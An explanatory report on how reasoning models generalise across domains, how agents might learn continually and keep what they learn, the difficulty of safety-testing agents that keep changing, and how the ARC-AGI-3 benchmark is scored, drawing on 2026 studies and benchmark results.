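Cheng and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen models, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains, then tested every copy in all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain was used for training. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) improved mainly when the model had been trained in that same domain. The researchers suggest that pretraining had covered the first group well, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out abilities the model already had.

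Transfer was also weaker for harder tasks. Training in other domains helped with routine school competition problems and short programs, but helped much less with the hardest competition problems and hardly at all with Chollet's grid puzzles.

Reinforcement learning focused on one domain can leave a model weak in others. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-weight model whose reinforcement learning focused on mathematics, scored 47.5% on a demanding mathematics competition, while a model that Cheng and colleagues trained on a mix of domains scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5%, while the mixed-domain model, which had practised on puzzles of the same kind, scored 45.2%.

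Letting a model try each problem many times helps separate new skill from knowledge it already had. With 64 attempts per competition problem, the smaller untrained model caught up with its trained version, so training had mostly made correct solutions more frequent. On zebra puzzles, the trained models solved problems that the untrained ones couldn't solve even with many attempts, so training seems to have taught them a new skill.

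*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 5,000 problems from each of four domains. Its logic problems are about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
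| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The pattern matches Cheng and colleagues' results. Any practice helps with mathematics, whereas only practice on logic problems brings the logic score to 97.7%.

The gains in mathematics and science are probably inflated, though. The model began at about 10% on the science test, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for the same untrained model: 43.4% on a subset of those science questions, and 71.6% in mathematics rather than about 40%. Training then raised its mathematics score by six to nine points, mostly by reducing reasoning errors. That gain is a more believable estimate of what carries over.

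### When practice in one domain harms another

Cheng and colleagues compared a model trained on difficult mathematics problems with one trained on problems of mixed difficulty. The first model scored 5.9 points higher on the hardest mathematics test but did worse on a test of short programs, scoring 73.1% compared with 82.3%.

The order of training matters too. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but only 25.4%, about the level of guessing, after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%. When they trained on three domains in turn, the worst order gave a logic score of 63.8%. Mixing all three throughout raised it to 95.4%, higher than training on logic alone. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from training on one domain for a long time without the others.

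Yang, Liu and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason why training can help, do nothing or harm. A training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces errors in the current domain, A. For a small step, its effect on another domain, B, is approximately

$$L_B(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx L_B(\theta) - \eta \, (g_A \cdot g_B)$$

Here θ represents the weights, η is the step size, and L is the loss that training is meant to reduce. The gradients g show how each domain would change the weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and B improves as well. If they are perpendicular, B stays the same, and if they point in opposing directions, B gets worse.

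They used this to choose what to practise next, favouring domains whose gradients agreed with those of the others. Across 14 tests, two small models scored 1.6 to 2.8 points higher with this method than with other ways of choosing. Mathematics, the domain developers rely on most, was among the least helpful to the rest. Practice with tables improved simulation by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for the same amount of mathematics. This qualifies Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that simulation needs its own practice, because practice in a sufficiently similar domain can replace it.

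### Rewards for tasks without a correct answer

Many valuable tasks, such as giving advice, have no correct answer for a program to check. For these tasks, developers can use a reward model, a network that scores responses after learning which ones people prefer. Yin and colleagues tested how much the kind of reward matters by training copies of one model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward.

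| Training | Mathematics | Hard mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, with an answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, with a reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

Training on conversation improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though it used no reference answers. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but not nearly as much. Using more checkable questions didn't close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3 in conversation.

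So a small model, at least, can improve without checkable answers, even in mathematics. One reason may be that a good reward model has learned roughly what correct reasoning looks like. The conversation scores are imperfect evidence, because another language model assigned them and could have scored bad advice highly. Still, they suggest that agents are weak in open-ended work partly because of what developers chose to reward.

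### More environments or a new way of learning

If narrow practice causes the problem, the obvious remedy is broader practice. *SPADE* (2026) describes a growing consensus that the next advances in training agents will come from more environments rather than better algorithms. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues for training agents in many worlds with different rules, because most agents train in a narrow set of fixed environments and their performance often collapses when the rules change.

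There is some evidence that more varied training helps agents in domains they weren't trained in. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial ones spread over four kinds of task. The more varied set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained in one environment usually improve in others too, but far less than in the one they trained in, and they sometimes get worse. The choice of environments matters as well as the number. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents' skills transfer better from environments that give them rich information and demand complex planning.

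Nobody knows how far adding training environments can improve agents' performance in unfamiliar domains. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that agents used unfamiliar software tools better as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase brought a smaller gain, which the paper describes as diminishing returns, but it also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

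Sutskever doubts that broader practice or more computing will be enough. He says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and considers this the most fundamental problem. People show that better generalization is possible, and he believes a principle of machine learning explains it. He has ideas about the principle but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody else can assess them. He also allows that human neurons may do more computing than most researchers think, which would make people harder to match. The mathematical results of 2026 come from the domain with the densest practice, so they don't refute him.

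Lambert is sceptical for a different reason. He expects models to be superhuman at engineering the computer systems that run AI within a few years, and he thinks AI could automate much of the research on pretraining in two to three years. That will make experiments far easier, but he doesn't expect it to make models "dramatically different in nature". He thinks economically valuable superhuman ability may remain limited to mathematics and coding.

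Benjamin Todd gives the best reply in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), where he argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He finds rapid progress nearly everywhere, including in philosophical argument, and estimates that AI's performance on hard-to-check tasks lags its performance on easy-to-check ones by only a couple of years. Tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so he thinks the usual training methods still work on those that are hard to check but take longer. He concedes that research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. Yin and colleagues' results fit his view that skills transfer between the two kinds of task. But a model could improve steadily in every domain developers train it for and still need training for each new one.

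Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He still thinks current models are narrow. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now argues that AI doesn't need to be general to do AI research, because that research resembles the checkable part of mathematics. A laboratory needs only a measurement showing that a training method works, not a deep theory of why.

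Patel adds that learning algorithms tend to be useful far beyond the problem they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, for example, but it also works for text and images in general. If AI systems could discover a better learning algorithm by trying huge numbers of ideas, narrow skill at research would produce a general learner. So even if Sutskever is right that a principle is missing, Patel expects machines to find it.

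Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a measurement is the easy part, and that most of the work is defining one that models can't game. Patel suggested several measurements, including how well a model predicts unseen text, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. Predicting text well may reflect wide reading rather than fast learning, and a video game tests learning only while it is new to the model. Passing the relativity test would be convincing, but if every candidate failed, researchers would learn as little as the coding model does from eight failed attempts.

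Patel relies partly on a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly thanks to AI. Karthik Tadepalli replies in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that this is evidence about automating AI research, not about getting from there to expertise in every field. That step could be slow if it depends on collecting data from other domains.

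Patel answers that better data has mostly meant better filtering and better artificial examples, which AI researchers can produce without knowing other fields. He bases this on a study he funded of public pretraining data from 2019 to 2026. His answer is fair for subjects that people have written about, but filtering can't recover what a video editor knows about a client if nobody recorded it. A new algorithm would have to learn such things on the job.

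In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

The two sides disagree about whether a model that has already trained in a hundred domains needs much less practice to learn the next one. The cross-domain studies can't settle this, because nearly all of them fix the amount of practice and compare the final scores. Their models are also far smaller than the leading ones.

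## Can agents learn on the job and keep what they learn?

A new video editor might learn in the first week that a client hates fast cuts, and in the third month that the same client always changes the ending the night before a deadline. No training set contains these facts, so an agent in the same job would have to learn them at work and still remember them a year later. In-context learning can let the agent pick them up, but the agent loses them when the session ends.

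*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes what lasting learning involves with a short formula. A learner consists of its weights, θ, and the lasting state of its harness, s, which includes notes, memories and saved procedures. New experience, e, updates one or both:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Most of today's agents learn only by changing s, not θ. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) accept changes to either, or to an agent's tools or overall design. They require that the change comes from the agent's own experience and has a lasting effect on its behaviour, and that the agent has some way of exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative. Following an instruction once and then losing it therefore doesn't count as learning in this sense.

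### Four places to keep a lesson

Suppose the editing agent reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour, and its context holds one million. Everything stays in view until the context fills up after 20 hours, around the middle of the third working day. A month of 160 working hours produces eight million tokens, so at least seven million have to be kept outside the context. A long context is also expensive because the model has to take all of it into account at every step, although providers can lower the price by storing and reusing earlier calculations.

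The agent can write notes and files instead. The whole month's record would take up only about 32 megabytes, so there is plenty of disk space. The hard part is choosing what to write down and finding it again at the right moment. A note about fast cuts doesn't help if the agent only searches for notes about endings. The agent can also save small programs. Once it has worked out how to export a film in the client's odd format, it can save the program that does this and run it again next time.

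When the context is nearly full, the harness can replace earlier work with a compressed summary, and the agent continues from there. If each summary takes up 50,000 tokens, the month requires eight rounds of summarizing. If each round has a 90% chance of preserving a particular detail, a detail from the first morning has about a 43% chance of surviving the month. The model also has to predict which details later work will need.

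Finally, developers can train the lesson into the weights, so that it takes up no space in the context and the agent doesn't have to look it up. Training is useful for skills, such as a sense of timing, that nobody can write down completely. But it takes computing power and can damage what the model had already learned, and a lesson in the weights is hard to inspect or delete.

### How much does memory help?

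*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of memory by running agents on the same problems with and without their earlier experience, whereas ARC-AGI-3 measures how agents pick up skills within a single environment. *Continual Learning Bench* has six domains, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure table names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

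The researchers express the benefit of memory as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with memory} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

For example, if an agent scores 20 out of 100 when it starts fresh and 40 with memory, it has gained 20 of the 80 points still available, or 25%. The best system gained about that much. The table compares different kinds of memory used with the same model.

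| Model | Kind of memory | Normalised gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with automatic summaries | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model keeps | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which stores and retrieves short memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
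| GPT-5.4 | Codex, with automatic summaries | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model keeps | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in context beats systems designed to manage memory. The results support this for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched full context at the same price. The test also favors full context, because each series contains only tens of problems. An agent with eight million tokens of history couldn't keep all of it in context.

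Memory helped every system in the study on average, but it did harm in some cases. Agents settled on early, mistaken beliefs and kept them even when feedback showed they were wrong. Memory systems also stored false generalisations and outdated facts. After the database changes, for instance, an agent that trusts its old notes may waste queries on the old table names, while an agent with no memory looks up the new ones. In the medical domain, where agents had to draw conclusions across several studies, no system learned much. Experts had confirmed that there was a pattern to find, but misleading correlations seem to have confused the agents.

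The researchers also measured separately how much agents carried over to the first problem after a change and how much they learned between changes. With full context, GPT-5.4 carried over almost nothing, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most, even though its total gain was smaller than with full context. In a job that lasts years and keeps changing, what an agent carries over may be more valuable than what it learns between changes.

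*AhaBench* (2026) holds a later test fixed and varies the experience that comes before it. In one part, agents try to work out the hidden explanation behind a story. Earlier experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 12.57 points higher than when it attempted the same stories without it. Hints also helped, but every model lost much of that gain when the researchers took the hints away. In another part, models learned a method of computation. When they could no longer see its explanation and code, their accuracy on new problems fell by 32 to 90 points, and four models solved at most 6%. So the models could follow a good note but had great trouble working out for themselves what it should contain.

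*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a chip team using an old processor design has to decide which later bug fixes it needs. The agent lists the relevant fixes in the first assignment, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, write patches, get security approval and warn customers. The agent's weights stay fixed, but its harness keeps whatever the agent saves from one task to the next.

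The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, and it completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures understate how often it passed the assignments it attempted, because a failed assignment ends the task and the remaining ones also count as failures. An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each assignment it attempted would complete almost the same share of assignments. Passing also requires meeting every criterion, and each assignment in the chip task has 25 to 36 criteria.

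The completion rate doesn't measure how much an agent learned, since a stronger model would complete more assignments even with no memory. When agents could read feedback on a failed assignment and try again, the typical system's completion rate rose by 5.3 percentage points, though some of that improvement may come from the second try alone.

The benchmark's developers also rank learners by how much of their own learning process they control. In products such as Claude Cowork and Codex, people design the procedure for saving memories, and the agent has some choice over what to save. A general learner would have to adapt how it learns to an unfamiliar domain without people designing a new procedure, an ability the developers place one level higher.

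Neither Asawa and colleagues nor *Continual Learning Exam* tested an agent whose weights changed as it worked. One way to build such an agent is test-time training, which turns the material the model is working on into a small training exercise and uses it to adjust the model's weights. This is only a more powerful kind of in-context learning if the adjustments disappear after the task, but keeping them creates problems that keeping notes doesn't.

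### What goes wrong when training never stops

One problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new overwrites older skills. Researchers have known about it in neural networks since 1989. A tiny network with two weights, both starting at zero, can show how it happens. Task A requires the weights to add up to 10, and training raises them equally, to 5 and 5. Task B requires the first weight to be 7, so training on B alone leaves the network with 7 and 5. These add up to 12, so the network can no longer do A. Weights of 7 and 3 would have worked for both tasks, but nothing in B's training pushed the second weight down.

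Practising both tasks together would have led to that solution. Something similar happened to the language model whose science performance fell back to the level of guessing after further training on mathematics, and mixed practice largely prevented such harm. Developers can mix old examples into new training, discourage changes to the weights that older skills depend on, or add new weights and leave the old ones alone. An agent that learns every day would need one of these protections each time.

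Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. The best-known demonstration is in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-wrote. Using photographs from 1,000 categories, a network learned to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, then another two, and so on for thousands of equally difficult tasks. At first, it reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, it learned about as well as a linear network, the simplest kind, or worse.

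The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk. Standard reinforcement learning worked at first, but it worked less well each time the researchers changed how slippery the floor was. Even on a floor that never changed, the robot improved for about three million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time.

The researchers found that many units in the networks had gone dormant, producing almost no output for any input, and that others had become nearly identical. A new network's random weights give it a variety of units to build on, but long training uses up that variety.

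Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network in the usual way but keeps replacing a few of its least useful units with new random ones. It keeps a running score, u, of how much each unit contributes:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here h is the unit's current output, and each w is the weight of a connection from it to the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that total 4 settles at a score of 2. If its output were only 0.01, it would settle at 0.04, making it a candidate for replacement. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it can't affect the rest of the network. It is also protected from replacement for a while, because its score of zero would otherwise make it the next unit replaced. Replacement is rare, happening about once every 200 updates in one layer of 512 units.

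With continual backpropagation, the photograph network kept its ability to learn. In another test, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time. With standard training, it ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all 100, but continual backpropagation removed the gap. The walking robot also kept adapting when the researchers combined the method with a penalty on large weights. In the photograph test, such a penalty alone kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks, so this simple precaution may provide much of the benefit.

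These networks were tiny by present standards. A comparable study of large language models would have been far too expensive, so the results don't show how quickly such models lose plasticity, or whether they do at all. In a further test on handwritten digits, the smaller networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest tested lost some.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton now runs Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They founded it in 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They want to build an agent that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. They base their argument on what they call the big world hypothesis. Javed's version, in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger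 than the agent, and the agent couldn't represent the best way to behave even with unlimited data.

Suppose a courier can remember 1,000 streets in a city of 100,000 and works in a different district each month. If the courier learns 1,000 streets before starting and never updates them, only about 1% of the streets in a new district will be familiar on average. With the same memory, a courier who keeps replacing old streets with new ones will soon know most of the district, though never the whole city.

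In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two founders argue that no simulator can match the world's complexity and call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also finds the term "continual learning" odd, because until recently nobody would have imagined any other kind of learning.

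Rich Sutton has called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needs fundamentally new ideas, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines his design, in which every component learns continually and each weight has its own learning rate, which the system also learns. In principle, weights that store settled knowledge could then change slowly while others change fast.

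The 2024 experiments don't establish Sutton's claim that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. In the image test with 100 categories, the network kept practising the old ones so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results. In the photograph test, the researchers measured how well the network learned each new pair, but not whether it could still do the earlier ones. Replacing only the least-used units should limit the damage to old skills, but these experiments were designed to test whether the network could keep learning.

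In *Richard Sutton*, Patel summarizes Sutton's view that language models can't learn on the job however large they get, so continual learning will need a new architecture, which would make a separate training phase unnecessary. Patel suggested to him that language models could instead be the foundation for this kind of learning. But Patel also considers their failure to learn on the job a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The article also quotes more optimistic views from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that the problem may be easier than it looks, and whose researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That year's benchmarks don't show one so far, though newer models have come out since those tests.

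There is a good case that long contexts and careful notes will be enough for agents to learn on the job and keep what they learn. Files can store far more than an agent needs, and people can read, correct and delete them. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) points out that an agent can get better at its job without a new model, for instance by learning which tool to choose. Asawa and colleagues' results suggest that a model given its full history makes some use of it, and contexts may continue to grow.

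How much notes can help depends on what the agent has to learn. The client's dislike of fast cuts is a new fact that involves familiar concepts, so a one-sentence note is enough. A domain with unfamiliar concepts is harder, because a model can only use a note it can interpret. The Sudoku network in Gangloff and Hůla's experiment did worse with an accurate description of an unfamiliar kind of rule than with no description. But a network with fixed weights can learn some new skills by experiment, as AdA did in XLand, at least when training has prepared it for that kind of experiment.

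Notes may be enough for most office jobs, which largely combine things people have already written about. Sutton and Javed's argument is stronger for a robot in an unfamiliar body or a scientist in a field that doesn't exist yet. To find out when notes stop being enough, researchers would have to give the same long series of tasks to two copies of a model, one that keeps notes and one that also updates its weights.

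### Pooling what many copies learn

A company can run thousands of copies of one agent. Patel describes a scenario in which the copies do different jobs and merge what they learn into a single model.

Copies of an agent can produce too much material for the simplest method, which is to put it all in one context. If 1,000 copies each work eight hours a day at 50,000 tokens an hour, they produce 400 million tokens a day, enough to fill 400 contexts of a million tokens. A person or a system has to record the work, judge which parts went well, extract lessons and decide what to do when the lessons conflict. The lessons then have to reach every copy without making the copies worse at what they already do well. Some lessons shouldn't spread at all, such as what a copy at a law firm learned about a client.

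Some of these steps already exist as products. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a system that combines records of an agent's work with experts' comments and test results. It then proposes and ranks changes to the agent's instructions, saved skills or underlying model. The tools for analysing the records are generally available, while those for optimising and training the agent are still in preview. Lessons are easiest to share as notes, because a new instruction can reach every copy of the agent at once. But if all the notes are kept together, most will be irrelevant to any given task, and the right one will be harder to find.

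Combining changes to the weights is harder. Two copies of the tiny network start with weights of 5 and 5. One learns a job that raises the left-hand weight to 7, and the other learns a job that lowers the right-hand weight to 3. Adding the two changes gives 7 and 3, which is perfect for both jobs and still satisfies task A. Averaging them gives 6 and 4, so neither job is fully learned. But if both copies had learned the first job, adding their changes would push the left-hand weight to 9, while averaging them would correctly give 7. Whoever combines the changes therefore has to know which lessons are the same. In a network with billions of weights that affect one another, nobody can tell this by looking at the changes.

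Developers can avoid the problem by pooling the records and training one model on all of them, mixed with older material to prevent forgetting. They already do something close to this between releases, but people choose the data and the schedule. Judging the work is probably the hardest step to automate. A program can check whether code passed its tests, but a client may take months to decide whether a film was good and may never explain why.

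Pooling also doesn't let each copy learn from fewer examples. If learning a trade takes 10,000 examples, 1,000 copies working in that trade can collect them in an afternoon, but a trade with three practitioners and a few cases a year would still supply too few. Patel's scenario would therefore produce a system that is superhuman across common jobs well before it produces a general learner in the strict sense.

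### Testing a system that keeps changing

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent in January and finds that it can't help anyone make a dangerous virus. By June, one copy has spent five months learning in a biology laboratory, and the January result no longer describes what that copy can do. If copies in 1,000 workplaces learn separately, they soon become 1,000 different agents that the evaluator hasn't tested.

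*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, warns that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. An agent that saves notes can change even if its weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning Exam* treats an agent as its weights together with its saved state, so a test with an empty notebook leaves out part of the agent. An evaluator can copy the notebook into the test, and a company can delete a dangerous note, but doing the same for a lesson stored in the weights is much harder.

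Pooled learning would make testing easier in one respect. If copies receive new lessons only through a central update, a company can test each update before release and restore the previous version if something is wrong. But testing makes it harder for the copies to learn quickly. If the tests take two weeks and the copies need daily updates, the company has to hold back 14 updates or release them untested.

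Sutskever now places more importance on releasing powerful AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine before they see it. Patel argued to him that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. A fix to Linux lasts until somebody changes the code, but a learning agent could lose a correction through catastrophic forgetting, as it could lose a skill. Its developers would therefore have to keep repeating safety tests it had already passed.

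## How well do agents learn environments they have never seen?

An agent may lose what it learned when a session ends, but it can learn a good deal within the session. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how quickly agents learn this way. It consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, and a model scored 100% in November.

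### The puzzles that came first

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes how AI systems caught up with the two earlier versions. Both use coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. ARC-AGI-1 is the original ARC, which Chollet released in 2019. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped. OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, were the first general-purpose models to make real progress.

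ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, gives the top score as 24%. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026.

The foundation believes leading models had trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. A program can check the answer to a puzzle, so a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation gave it grids of numbers without explaining which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do, so it had probably learned the colour code in training. Keeping the test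 puzzles secret does little to stop models from training for them if they closely resemble the public ones.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains the goal. In a game called cd82, for example, the player has to discover by trial and error that the task is to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to recreate a pattern in the top-left corner.

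Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses occasionally complete it, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

The games rely only on very general knowledge, such as that objects hold together and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go", so the games contain no clues like the key and door in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

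The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test companies' models over the internet, and reserves the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games share few rules with the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

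### How the scoring works

About ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants earned at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They saw each game once and had about 20 minutes to play it.

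The foundation therefore describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans. Humans can solve every game, but no individual could be expected to score 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, compared with two of the 14 who tried bp35. Some players may have given up early because an easier game paid the same $5.

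The scoring compares the agent's actions with people's. If *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, and *a* is the agent's number, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels get more weight, so level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. For a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, the score is

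$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The benchmark score is the average over all the games. Five levels are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Level | Median person's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
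| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 5 |

On level 3, the agent needs twice as many actions as the median person, so the ratio is 0.5, and squaring it gives 0.25. The weighted scores add up to 7.03 out of 15, so the agent gets 46.9% for the game. It could not have scored more than 66.7%, however efficiently it played, because it never finished level 5.

Squaring the ratio gives almost no credit for blind trial and error. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% for the level. To save money, the foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number, when completing the level would score only 4%. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, but an agent stopped on an early level also loses its chance to try the later ones.

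An agent that beats the human median on one level earns a small bonus, which can make up for slower play on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps each level's score at 1.15, whereas the paper's formula applies the cap before squaring and so allows about 1.32. Under either formula, an agent that scores 100% has finished every level but may have been slower than the median person on a few.

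Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

### Two harnesses and two sets of scores

A model's score depends heavily on what it can retain from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model sees the current screen and replies with a move and any notes to keep. Its reply carries over to the next turn, but the hidden reasoning behind it does not. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the hidden reasoning and compress the earlier part of a session that gets too long.

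The scores below are for the semi-private games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Standard scores for October and November. ARC Prize's results page doesn't label the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but it must come from the adapter if the Standard score is 81.2%.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
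| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI drew attention to the harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol completed all six levels of the bucket-and-paint game when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and compressed older material. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

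The settings help because the Standard harness keeps none of the model's reasoning except what it writes in its reply. Suppose the model studies the first few moves, decides that one key turns the bucket and another dips it, and rules out three other theories. It then replies with its next move and a short note. If the note leaves out a rejected theory, the model may waste moves testing it again, whereas the people in the study could remember their own thoughts.

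ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores at different settings, which show how much this matters. Reasoning effort controls how much hidden reasoning the model does before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
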